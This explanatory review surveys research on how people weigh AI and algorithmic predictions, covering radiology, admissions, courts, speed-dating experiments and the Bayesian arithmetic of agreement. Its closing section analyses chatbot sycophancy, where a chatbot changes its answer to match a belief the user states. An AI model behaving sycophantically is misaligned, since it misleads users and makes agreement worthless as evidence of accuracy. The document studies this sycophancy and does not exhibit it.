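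People may still overrate their own evidence in a particular case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, attribute under-response to AI more to people's overconfidence in the precision of their own information than to a lack of confidence in the AI. The two results are compatible because a director can accept that a model is right more often and still feel certain about the family in the current case.

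Discounting advice may also be a sensible habit that people bring into the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that outside the experiment, trusting others too much can turn out very badly for participants. That could explain why the habit persists even when an experiment pays people to drop it. But it doesn't make the habit suitable for a tested model with a known error rate.

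### Human and machine advisers

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Other research, including a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, found that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but that finding concerns trust built over many cases rather than the response to a single prediction.

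Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave participants identical advice, described as 80% accurate, and attributed it either to a person or to an AI. The advice actually came from the average answers of about 50 people, with some random changes. In one task, which resembled the director's, participants read a table with a person's state of residence, age, education, marital status, gender and race, and judged whether that person earned at least $50,000 a year.

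About two-thirds of participants in the income task thought an AI would do better than an average person, and more participants changed their answer when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI than from a person. In the task of spotting sarcasm in online comments, 80% thought people would do better, and more participants responded to advice labelled as human. Participants who used the advice moved their answers about equally far with either label.

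The label seems to matter because people infer quality from it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, found that information suggesting how good the adviser was had a stronger link to the weight of advice than any other factor in the analysis. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser was described as low in quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the adviser was described as high in quality. Beliefs about what AI does well have probably changed since 2022, so the preferences in the income and sarcasm tasks may be out of date, but the link between those beliefs and the use of advice is likely to last longer.

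### The radiology experiment

Guessing the year of an event is very different from professional work. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on past patients' chest X-rays. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, in four combinations: with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the clinical history. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each medical condition, the radiologists stated a probability that the patient had it and recommended whether to follow it up.

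The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image model that did not use the clinical history. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel, although other ways of building the reference standard gave similar results.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate.

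To find out how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own view, the researchers needed each radiologist's view of the same patient with and without the AI. In one part of the experiment, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In another part, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

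### The log-odds model

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to give each piece its own weight. Agarwal and colleagues use a model of this kind:

final log-odds = b × AI's evidence + d × own log-odds

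The person's own log-odds come from the probability they gave before seeing the prediction. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the AI gives this prediction when the condition is present and how often it does when the condition is absent. For a well-calibrated AI, that ratio equals the odds of its prediction divided by the odds of the base rate. Dividing by the base-rate odds avoids counting the base rate twice, since the person's own view already includes it. When the base rate is 50%, its odds are 1, so the AI's evidence is the log-odds of its prediction.

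If the AI's evidence and a radiologist's own evidence are independent, an ideal reasoner would give each a weight of 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 (b) and their own a weight of 0.88 (d), so evidence from the AI counted about 30% as much as equally strong evidence of their own. The researchers call this automation neglect.

Suppose half of all applicants to a nursery get a priority place. The director puts one family's chance at 30% and the model puts it at 80%. In natural logarithms, the director's log-odds are −0.85 and the model's are 1.39. If the evidence is independent and the director gives both sources full weight, the sum is 0.54, or a probability of 63%. A director with the radiologists' weights would get:

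0.26 × 1.39 + 0.88 × (−0.85) ≈ −0.39

That is about 40%, up from 30%. About two of those ten points don't come from the model's prediction, because a d of 0.88 alone raises 30% to 32%.

With these weights, the model would have to predict about 95% before the director thought a priority place more likely than not. A director who started at 20% would need a prediction of about 99%. Under full weighting, predictions of 70% and 80%, respectively, would have been enough. A prediction can therefore influence people in many cases but change very few yes-or-no decisions.

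These weights describe the radiologists as a group, and individuals varied. The formula also uses the same weights however far apart the two views are, but the students in Yaniv's experiments gave less weight to advice that was further from their own opinions.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Automation neglect alone would not explain why the AI failed to help. A person who gives good evidence too little weight still moves partway towards the right answer, which is better than not moving. In the experiment, however, seeing the AI's predictions made radiologists less accurate when the AI was uncertain, and also when they had been confident that a condition was absent.

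Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a second error, signal dependence neglect. The radiologist's assessment and the AI's prediction are based on the same X-ray, so much of their evidence overlaps, but the radiologists updated as if the prediction were independent of their own assessment.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates 50%, while the AI predicts 30% from the same image. If the AI has used everything the radiologist saw, and used it well, the best final estimate is 30%. But 30% is well above the 10% base rate, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence will count it in favour of the condition. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises from 50% to 59% instead of falling to 30%.

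Something similar appeared in the data. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' average probability, while ideal updating would have lowered it. The researchers also sorted the judgements by comparing the AI's evidence taken alone with what it added to the radiologist's own view. The change in error is on a scale from 0 to 1, where the average error was 0.22:

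| AI's evidence taken alone | Share of judgements | Change in error after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and is no stronger than it should be | 25% | −0.095 |
| Points the right way but is too strong | 52% | +0.032 |
| Points the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

The average hardly moved because the gains in the first group roughly cancelled the losses in the other two. A version of the model in which radiologists underweighted the AI but allowed for the overlap predicted improvements in all three groups, and it fitted the data worse. The researchers also considered whether radiologists only raised their estimates, perhaps for fear of liability if they missed something. This can't fully explain the results, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

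The evidence for this second error is less direct than the evidence that the AI did not help on average. The researchers had to assume, when estimating the overlap, that a radiologist's stated probabilities captured everything relevant that both the radiologist and the AI had seen. They also had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

If they are right, simply encouraging people to trust the AI more could do harm, because giving its evidence low weight limited the error from double counting. With full weight on that evidence, the radiologist who went from 50% to 59% would have gone to 79%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without the AI. In later work on fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave the uncertain ones to people along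 with the AI's prediction, though showing them the prediction added negligible benefit.

### When both have read the same table

Overlap is likely to be greater with a table of facts than with an X-ray. A radiologist may notice something in an image that the AI missed, but the nursery director and the model have the same eight cues. If the director knows nothing else about the family, the 30% and the 80% are two estimates from the same evidence, so multiplying their odds to get 63% would be a mistake.

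The right final estimate depends on whether the director's or the model's interpretation of the cues is more accurate. If the model has learned from many cases how the cues combine, and the director has no reason to think it is inaccurate for this kind of family, the final estimate should be close to 80%.

| How the director combines the two views | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 30% |
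| Uses the radiologists' estimated weights | 40% |
| Treats both as independent and gives them full weight | 63% |
| Accepts that the model has used the same facts better | 80% |

In the theoretical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), one of the two main factors that determine whether AI assistance helps is the value of what the AI adds to the information the person already has. An accurate AI may add very little for someone who interprets the same facts equally well, though it can add a great deal for someone who has the facts but combines them badly.

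When the director knows something that was not in the model's data, there is good reason to depart from the prediction, and how far depends on what the director knows. Suppose a parent calls to say that the job with long absences has ended and the new one is ten minutes from home, but the application still lists the employment as challenging. If news like this is four times as common among families who end up on the waiting list as among those who get priority, it divides the odds of priority by four. The model's 80%, or 4 to 1, becomes 1 to 1, or 50%. The decent flat and the parent at home should not lower the estimate further, because the model's prediction already reflects them.

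Clinical history shaped what the radiologists expected an X-ray to show. A shadow on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes an infection more likely, and its absence makes cancer more likely. The AI, CheXpert, could not use this history, so a radiologist who had it could improve on the AI's prediction.

### Naive averaging

Many people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weights each time, whether or not they have useful information that the algorithm lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call this naive advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

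A shop manager who always averages their own forecast with an algorithm's can rely on the algorithm too much in one case and too little in another. For example, the algorithm might predict sales of 100 umbrellas, while the manager correctly expects 140 because of a large outdoor festival that the algorithm doesn't account for. The average is 120, which is too low because the manager has given up half of a valuable correction. The next day the algorithm predicts sales of 100 scarves, and the manager guesses 80 with no special knowledge. The average is 90, which is worse than accepting the algorithm's prediction.

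Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They found this bias towards giving the algorithm's prediction a constant weight, and calculated that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, they told participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they discouraged participants from averaging the algorithm's prediction with their own and encouraged them to depart from it only because of information the algorithm lacked. Error fell by 34%.

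For the nursery director, this means starting from the model's 80% and asking what the application leaves out. That is a different task from deciding how much to trust the model in general. It also avoids much of the double counting, because the director no longer adds their own reading of the table to a prediction made from the same table.

Two directors can have the same average weight of advice even if one adopts the model's prediction in most cases and rejects it completely in a few, while the other always settles somewhere between the prediction and their own estimate. The first director might be using private knowledge well, but the second is almost certainly wasting it.

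### Admissions officers

Field studies have produced less consistent results than laboratory studies. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 real applications to a selective US university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, using the same method and the same kinds of information but slightly different years of past data. The models were similarly accurate overall, but they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of applicants.

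For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. This let them compare the effects of higher and lower scores without deliberately giving anybody a worse prediction. Among applicants for whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant (standard error 0.33). It also didn't grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, though one would expect it to if the officers had been following the score.

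The experiment rules out effects larger than about one percentage point, which is a quarter of the 4% admission rate. Suppose the higher score was worth a doubling of the odds and the officers gave it the radiologists' weight of 0.26. The odds of admission would rise by about 20%, taking the rate from 4.0% to roughly 4.7%, an effect too small for the experiment to rule out. With the same weight, a score worth four times the odds would have raised the rate to about 5.6%, which the experiment does rule out. The officers may therefore have given the score some weight, but they clearly did not treat it as decisive.

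The study also compared one score with another but did not test what would happen without a score. The researchers did not record what officers thought of an applicant beforehand, so the weight of advice cannot be calculated.

### Child-welfare screeners and judges

Lee and colleagues also review studies of child-welfare hotlines, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong estimate of the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Many laboratory participants fail to show this kind of appropriate reliance. One plausible reason for the difference is that hotline staff know things about a report that are not in the score.

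Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that the workers' decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were also more even across racial groups than the algorithm's would have been. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases they sent for investigation was 9%, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. The smaller gap doesn't establish that the workers' decisions were more accurate.

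Results from the courts are more mixed. In a randomised trial, Imai and colleagues (2023) found that giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that in felony sentencing in Virginia, higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The tool did not bring the public safety gains its designers had expected.

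Departing from a score does not always improve a decision. Kentucky introduced bail recommendations based on risk scores, and Albright found in 2019 that judges more often overrode them to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants. The judges' use of discretion widened a racial gap, whereas the Allegheny County workers' narrowed one. How far professionals move towards a prediction is therefore weak evidence of whether they are right to depart from it.

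### Why professionals may barely move

The admissions officers could read recommendation letters and reports from school counsellors, which the models did not have. Private information like this can justify large departures from a score, and other professionals seem to use it too. In a randomised trial of algorithm-assisted student advising at Georgia State University, Schechtman and colleagues estimated in 2025 that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context outside the algorithm.

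The officers may also have learned little from the score. The models were trained on the university's past decisions, so each score estimated what the admissions office would normally do with such an applicant. An experienced officer who has just read the file probably has a good idea of that already. A nursery director would similarly learn little from a model trained on the director's own past decisions, except when the director was being inconsistent.

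An organisation's instructions to staff about how to use a score can matter too. The university presented its score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and no applicant advanced or failed because of it. Lee and colleagues point out that their result could mean officers gave the score little weight in general, or that they took it seriously but ignored differences of a point or two. An office that gave its staff less time or less discretion might get a very different result.

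These are fairly sensible reasons for not moving, but the radiology experiment shows that professionals can also underweight a prediction and make worse judgments as a result. The radiologists who saw only the X-ray had no clinical history to justify departing from the AI's prediction, and the AI was better than most of them. Expertise may contribute to the problem. In Yaniv's experiments, the better-informed students discounted advice more. That makes sense when the adviser is another student, but much less when it is a model that outperforms most experts.

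Some professionals also accept the prediction and still decide against it. A judge who gives a young defendant a short sentence despite a high risk score may fully believe the score but think youth is a reason for mercy. Admissions officers have to balance competing goals when they put together a class. In such cases, the decision doesn't show how far the prediction changed the person's expectation. A researcher would have to record the expectation and the decision separately, as Agarwal and colleagues did with radiologists.

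## Do people trust a model more when it agrees with them?

A prediction can change what a person thinks of both the case and the model. The nursery director who expected the family to go on the waiting list, and then saw the model predict "Priority accept", may conclude that the family is needier than it looked or that the model is unreliable. Since people often don't learn the outcome, they may judge a model by how often it agrees with them.

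A model's agreement could make people more confident in the answer they already have, less careful in checking the prediction, or more reliant on the model in later cases. Evidence for one of these effects is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### Equal accuracy, different agreement

If people are reasonably good at a task, a model that often agrees with them will usually be accurate too. To find out whether agreement itself affects trust, an experiment has to vary agreement while keeping accuracy the same. Lu and Yin (2021) did this in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* by choosing what the models predicted.

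The 301 participants, recruited on Amazon's crowd-work platform, read 22 facts about a real speed date, such as the two people's ages, what one of them wanted in a partner and how that person had rated the other. Participants predicted whether that person would want to meet the other again, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. Nobody told them whether they or the model had been right.

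In a pilot study, 315 people judged a pool of 214 dates and rated their confidence. Lu and Yin picked 20 dates about which people felt unusually sure and at least 80% had given the same answer. The majority was right about 14 of these dates and wrong about six, so a model that always matched the majority would be 70% accurate. To lower agreement while keeping accuracy at 70%, the researchers reversed that model's predictions in pairs, each with one date the majority got right and one it got wrong.

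| Agreement with the majority | Correct on the 14 dates most people got right | Correct on the 6 dates most people got wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 0 | 70% |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 70% |
| 40% | 8 | 6 | 70% |

The majority guessed wrong on only six dates, so the researchers could reverse at most six pairs, and agreement could not go below 40%. They also had every model predict a second meeting equally often. Individual participants didn't always side with the majority, so their own agreement with the three models averaged 90%, 67% and 45%.

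Participants then judged ten more dates, chosen because people tend to feel unsure about them. The three models now made identical predictions, again 70% accurate, so any difference in reliance had to come from the first 20 dates. When participants disagreed with the model, those who had seen the 100% model switched to its answer more often than those who had seen the 40% model, by about half a standard deviation. The middle group did not differ significantly from either.

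Reliance rose on the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. The more a model agreed with participants, the more accurate, competent and reliable they also thought it was. People relied least on the 40% model, although it was potentially the most useful of the three because it was right about every date that most people got wrong.

### When people know the accuracy

In a second experiment, 466 people judged the same 30 dates and were told the model's accuracy on the first 20 after judging them. The models agreed with the majority on 50% or 80% of those 20 dates and were 50% or 80% accurate, in all four combinations. On the last ten dates, participants relied more on the model if they had been told it was 80% accurate. Earlier agreement had no significant effect. Among people told that the model was 80% accurate, those who had agreed with it more often switched to its answer slightly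 less, but not significantly so.

Lu and Yin suggest that these participants had learned something about their own accuracy. Someone who disagreed with the model about 10 of 20 dates and then learns it was right about 16 must have been wrong in at least six of those disagreements, while someone who disagreed only four times could have been right about every date. The first person has more reason to doubt their own judgement and follow the model.

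Agreement still affected what people thought of the model. Participants who had learned that it was 80% accurate rated it as more competent, reliable and understandable if it had agreed with them more. But they did not rely on it more, which shows why researchers measure trust and reliance separately.

The experiment doesn't prove that stating the accuracy removes the effect completely. It compared 50% agreement with 80%, whereas the clear result in the first experiment came from comparing 40% with 100%, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. An accuracy figure based on 20 cases is also imprecise, since an observed 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

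A model's overall accuracy doesn't tell people which predictions to doubt. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked laypeople to judge whether 15 photographed skin lesions were cancerous, with help from a model that was correct on 12 of them. Showing the model's confidence as a frequency, adjusted to match its actual performance, helped people adjust their reliance. Percentages were not enough, even with the same adjustment. The frequency format also reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence so that it favours what one already believes.

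When the model disagreed with them, participants' willingness to switch also depended on their first answer, because they tended to prefer a false alarm to a missed cancer.

### How sure people are when they agree or disagree

In Lu and Yin's first two experiments, people formed their impression of the model from dates they tended to feel sure about. A third experiment, with 402 people, varied how sure people usually feel about the dates. Every model matched the majority on 8 of 12 dates and was right about 10, and participants did not learn its accuracy. For some participants, the model agreed with the majority mostly on dates people usually feel sure about, and for others mostly on dates people usually feel unsure about. The disagreements varied in the same way.

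Lu and Yin expected people to rely on a model more when it agreed with judgments they were confident in and less when it disagreed with them, but neither effect held in general. Disagreement with confident judgments reduced reliance among participants who had also been confident in most of the judgments the model agreed with, but made no significant difference among those who had mostly agreed with it on dates they were unsure about.

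Participants' ratings offer a possible explanation. Those who had agreed with the model on uncertain dates rated both the model and themselves as less accurate. The gap they perceived between the model's accuracy and their own followed much the same pattern as their reliance. A new nursery director who feels unsure about most applications might therefore keep relying on a model after a prediction that looks plainly wrong, because they don't trust their own reading either. Lu and Yin warn that this could lead people who feel they lack expertise to over-rely on a model.

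This result is less certain than the first one. Despite the design, the average number of dates on which participants agreed with the model ranged from 6.6 to 8.3 across the four groups. To make the groups comparable, Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with the model on at most eight dates. Excluding people because of how they answered weakens the protection that random assignment gives against other differences between the groups.

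### Little effect in predictions about defendants

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people defer more to a model that tends to agree with them, and found little evidence that they do. The 493 participants read descriptions of criminal defendants in Pennsylvania and predicted whether each would be rearrested within three years. They then saw a model's prediction and a probability, and could revise their answer.

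The researchers used two real models, each 66% accurate, that made opposite predictions about some defendants. Ten of the first 15 cases involved these defendants. After each participant's first answer, the researchers chose which model's prediction to show, so that it matched the participant's answer in nine, five or one of the ten cases, depending on the condition. In half the conditions, they also told participants whether the defendant had been rearrested.

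In the next 15 cases, everybody saw predictions from the same model. Earlier agreement had no significant effect on how often people's answers matched the model's. Among people who had received no feedback, those with five earlier matches switched to the model's answer about 9 percentage points more often than those with one match. This difference was not statistically significant overall, but it was among difficult cases. People with nine matches did not rely on the model more than those with five. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people with nine matches may have found the model redundant, while those with one may have thought it was error-prone.

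Feedback had a clearer effect, reducing reliance. The two models contradicted each other in all ten manipulated cases, so one of them was always wrong. Participants who received feedback would have seen the model fail in roughly half of those cases, which is a good reason to rely on it less.

Differences between the two studies may explain why their results differ. Fogliato and colleagues told all participants that the model was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched how often people were actually rearrested. Lu and Yin's second experiment also found no clear effect of earlier agreement once people knew something about the model's performance. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people tend to be unsure, while Lu and Yin's first experiment used cases where people felt sure. Fogliato and colleagues' study also had only about 80 people in each combination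 of agreement and feedback, so it could have missed a modest effect.

A model's agreement with people probably increases their later reliance on it when they have no other information about the model and feel sure of their own answers. There is much less reason to expect this effect in an office where staff know the model's track record.

### Psychologists, police officers and pathologists

Studies of professionals mostly test whether someone follows a prediction that matches their own view of the case. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental-health professionals and psychology students diagnosed a written case and then saw a recommendation from a mock AI system. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Participants who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations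 that differed from their own judgement.

*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) describes a similar result for Dutch police officers, who used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that fitted their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

These results are weaker evidence of bias than they may seem. A psychologist who accepts a recommendation that matches their earlier diagnosis may have given the AI no weight. The higher trust ratings are also unsurprising, because anyone who believes their own diagnosis will think a matching recommendation is probably correct. Neither finding shows that the psychologist would trust the same system more with the next patient.

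In a 2025 experiment, Rosbach and colleagues studied cases where the person and the AI were both wrong. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI recommendation that matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate reinforced the mistake, which Rosbach and colleagues call false confirmation. They had expected time pressure to strengthen the effect, but it seemed to weaken it. The sample was small, and when the AI's figure matches the pathologist's own, following the AI can't be distinguished from keeping the original estimate.

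Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) avoided that problem by changing whom the prediction was about. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. In the first experiment, they were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. In the second, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction again made no significant difference, so this selective following is not specific to AI.

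Those two experiments did not test officials. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with Dutch civil servants in a third experiment, they found no selective following. It took place shortly after a national scandal in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, selective following might return as memories of the scandal fade, but the experiment cannot show whether it would.

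### Choosing an adviser that recommends the opposite

People sometimes seem to want advice that disagrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people in the US and UK filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. Three AI advisers answered each dilemma, and participants chose the one they would want to consult. The table shows the advice for someone who values caring for others above achievement, and the share of choices each adviser received across all eight dilemmas.

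| What the adviser shares with the participant | Recommendation | Reason given | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| values and decision | go to the party | being there shows that you care | 31% |
| decision only | go to the party | going strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| values only | stay at home | caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Participants most often chose the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, and its lead over each of the others was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may value an alternative when it is based on something they care about.

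However, "opposite" here means opposite to the decision that a participant's values favoured, according to the questionnaire. The researchers did not ask participants what they would do, and somebody who cares a lot about friends may still want to stay at home. Two of the three advisers recommended the favoured decision, and together they received 60% of the choices. Only one adviser supported the other decision. If people had wanted the other decision 40% of the time and had always picked an adviser that agreed with what they wanted, the last row would look the same. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people prefer disagreement.

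The preference also faded when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or responding to an apology. Preference between the two advisers that shared participants' values shifted by 13 percentage points towards the one that also shared their decision, and no adviser had a reliable lead. Participants could now refuse to use any adviser, and did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about letting an adviser act for them. Agreement on the decision may matter more when people give up control, though participants here also had to choose without seeing what the advisers would recommend.

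### Confidence and checking

The increase in confidence is the best supported of the three possible effects of agreement. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues tested it with 81 people, who each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, they chose among three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation, presented as an AI's, and answered again. The researchers had scripted the recommendations so that four, selected at random, confirmed the participant's choice and the rest contradicted it.

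| | After confirmation | After contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Half of the participants' recommendations came in a human-like voice and half in a machine-like one, but the type of voice made no significant difference to any of the three results.

Confidence rose considerably when the AI agreed with people and barely fell when it disagreed, which Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias. Part of this contrast arises because some people switched to the AI's diagnosis after a contradiction, so they had no obvious reason to feel less sure. They were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one, while those who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points. A fairer comparison is between the gain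 of 0.96 after agreement and this loss of 0.36, and the difference is still considerable. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the people who kept their diagnosis may have been more confident to begin with or less impressed by the AI.

The gain in confidence itself is harder to attribute to differences between people or cases, because each participant had the AI agree with them in some cases and disagree in others, at random. The researchers had written a recommendation for every option, so the AI's agreement was no evidence that a participant was right, but participants could not have known that.

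Fogliato and colleagues found that agreement with the model raised people's confidence in their own predictions but had little effect on their reliance on the model. Among participants without feedback, those with five earlier matches rated their confidence 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those with one match. Nine matches added another 0.17 points, though the evidence for this increase was weaker. Confidence did not show this effect among participants who learned the real outcomes. Agreement also raised confidence in experiments with human advisers. In one cited by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, a partner's agreement raised confidence more than disagreement lowered it.

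It is less clear that agreement makes people check less. In the symptom experiment, participants decided much faster when the recommendation confirmed their answer. This could mean that they gave it less thought, but they also had less left to decide. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so the times can't show whether people missed more mistakes when they decided faster. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites more direct evidence from earlier work, in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less.

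People may also check less because accepting a prediction is usually less work than rejecting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants were more likely to accept wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for every error they flagged. Those who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably than those who favoured automation. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. The study did not test whether people trust a model more when it agrees with them, because participants did not record their own answer first. But the results suggest that workplace rules can unintentionally discourage checking, for example by requiring the nursery director to write a justification only when overriding the model.

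## When is it rational to judge a model by whether it says what you expected?

It can be rational to trust a model more because it agrees with you. A nursery director who is usually right about applications will agree with a good model more often than with a bad one, so agreement is some evidence of accuracy, even if nobody ever learns the outcomes. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the director is and whether the director and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

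### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Suppose every case has two possible outcomes. A person is right with probability p, a model is right with probability r, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. They agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give:

probability of agreement = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

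A person who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate model in 74% of cases (0.72 + 0.02) and with a 60% accurate model in 56% (0.48 + 0.08). Each agreement multiplies the odds that the model is the 90% accurate one by 0.74/0.56, or about 1.32. Each disagreement multiplies them by 0.26/0.44, or about 0.59. Eight agreements and two disagreements therefore multiply the odds by about 3.2.

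The result changes quickly with the person's own accuracy:

| Person's accuracy | Agreement with a 90% model | Agreement with a 60% model | What 8 agreements in 10 favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 56% | the better model, 3.2 to 1 |
| 60% | 58% | 52% | the better model, 1.8 to 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | neither |
| 40% | 42% | 48% | the worse model, 2.3 to 1 |

Rearranging the formula gives (1 − p) + r(2p − 1). When p = 0.5, the second term is zero, so the model's accuracy makes no difference to how often the two agree. When p is below 0.5, the second term is negative, so agreement is evidence against the model's accuracy.

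Few people predict worse than chance across a whole job, but many do on some kinds of case. For example, a director who expects the neediest families to get priority will be wrong about almost every child in poor health, so a model that agrees with the director about these children performs badly on them.

People also have to guess their own accuracy. Someone who is right half the time but believes they are right 80% of the time will infer odds of 3.2 to 1 from ten comparisons that contain no information. Real outcomes are much better evidence. Seeing the model make a definite mistake divides the odds that it is the better model by four. Seeing it disagree with someone who is in fact 80% accurate divides them by only about 1.7.

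### Shared errors

If a person's errors are independent of the model's, a person who is right 80% of the time would agree with a perfect model 80% of the time and with an imperfect model less often. So if the director agrees with the decision tree on 95% of several hundred applications, either the director is right more than 80% of the time or the two are making the same mistakes.

Shared mistakes can make a less accurate model agree with a person more often. Suppose a model gets wrong the same 20% of cases that the person does, plus another 20%. It is only 60% accurate, but it agrees with the person 80% of the time, because they are both right in 60% of cases and both wrong in 20%. The 90% accurate model with independent errors agrees with the person only 74% of the time, so someone choosing between the two by agreement would pick the less accurate one.

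A person and a model can easily make the same mistake when they use the same table, because a misleading cue may mislead both. This is even more likely when the model was trained on the office's past decisions. In Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment, the model that always matched the majority was an extreme case, since it repeated all of the majority's mistakes.

### Sources that give people what they expect

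A source that knows what its audience expects can deliberately match those expectations. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) start from the idea that a rational reader who is unsure of a newspaper's quality will think better of it when its reports match what the reader already believed. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality then have a reason to slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs, even though this can leave everybody worse off. The model predicts less slant where readers get independent evidence about what happened.

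Chatbots have a similar problem, which researchers call sycophancy. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines it as a change of answer caused by the user stating a belief. Agreement alone doesn't qualify, since the chatbot might have given the same answer anyway. The nursery's decision tree can't be sycophantic, because the director's guess is not one of its inputs. But if the director pastes the application into a chatbot and adds "I'd say waiting list", that guess could change the answer.

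Suppose a chatbot repeats the user's view half the time and otherwise gives its own answer. If the user is right 80% of the time, the chatbot will agree with them 87% of the time if its own answers are 90% accurate, and 78% of the time if they are 60% accurate. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the chatbot is the more accurate one by only 1.12. Each disagreement still multiplies those odds by 0.59, because it can only come from the chatbot's own answer. Eight agreements and two disagreements would favour the more accurate chatbot by 3.2 to 1 if it never repeated the user's view, but here they slightly favour the less accurate one. If the chatbot always repeats the user's view, agreement is no evidence of its accuracy.

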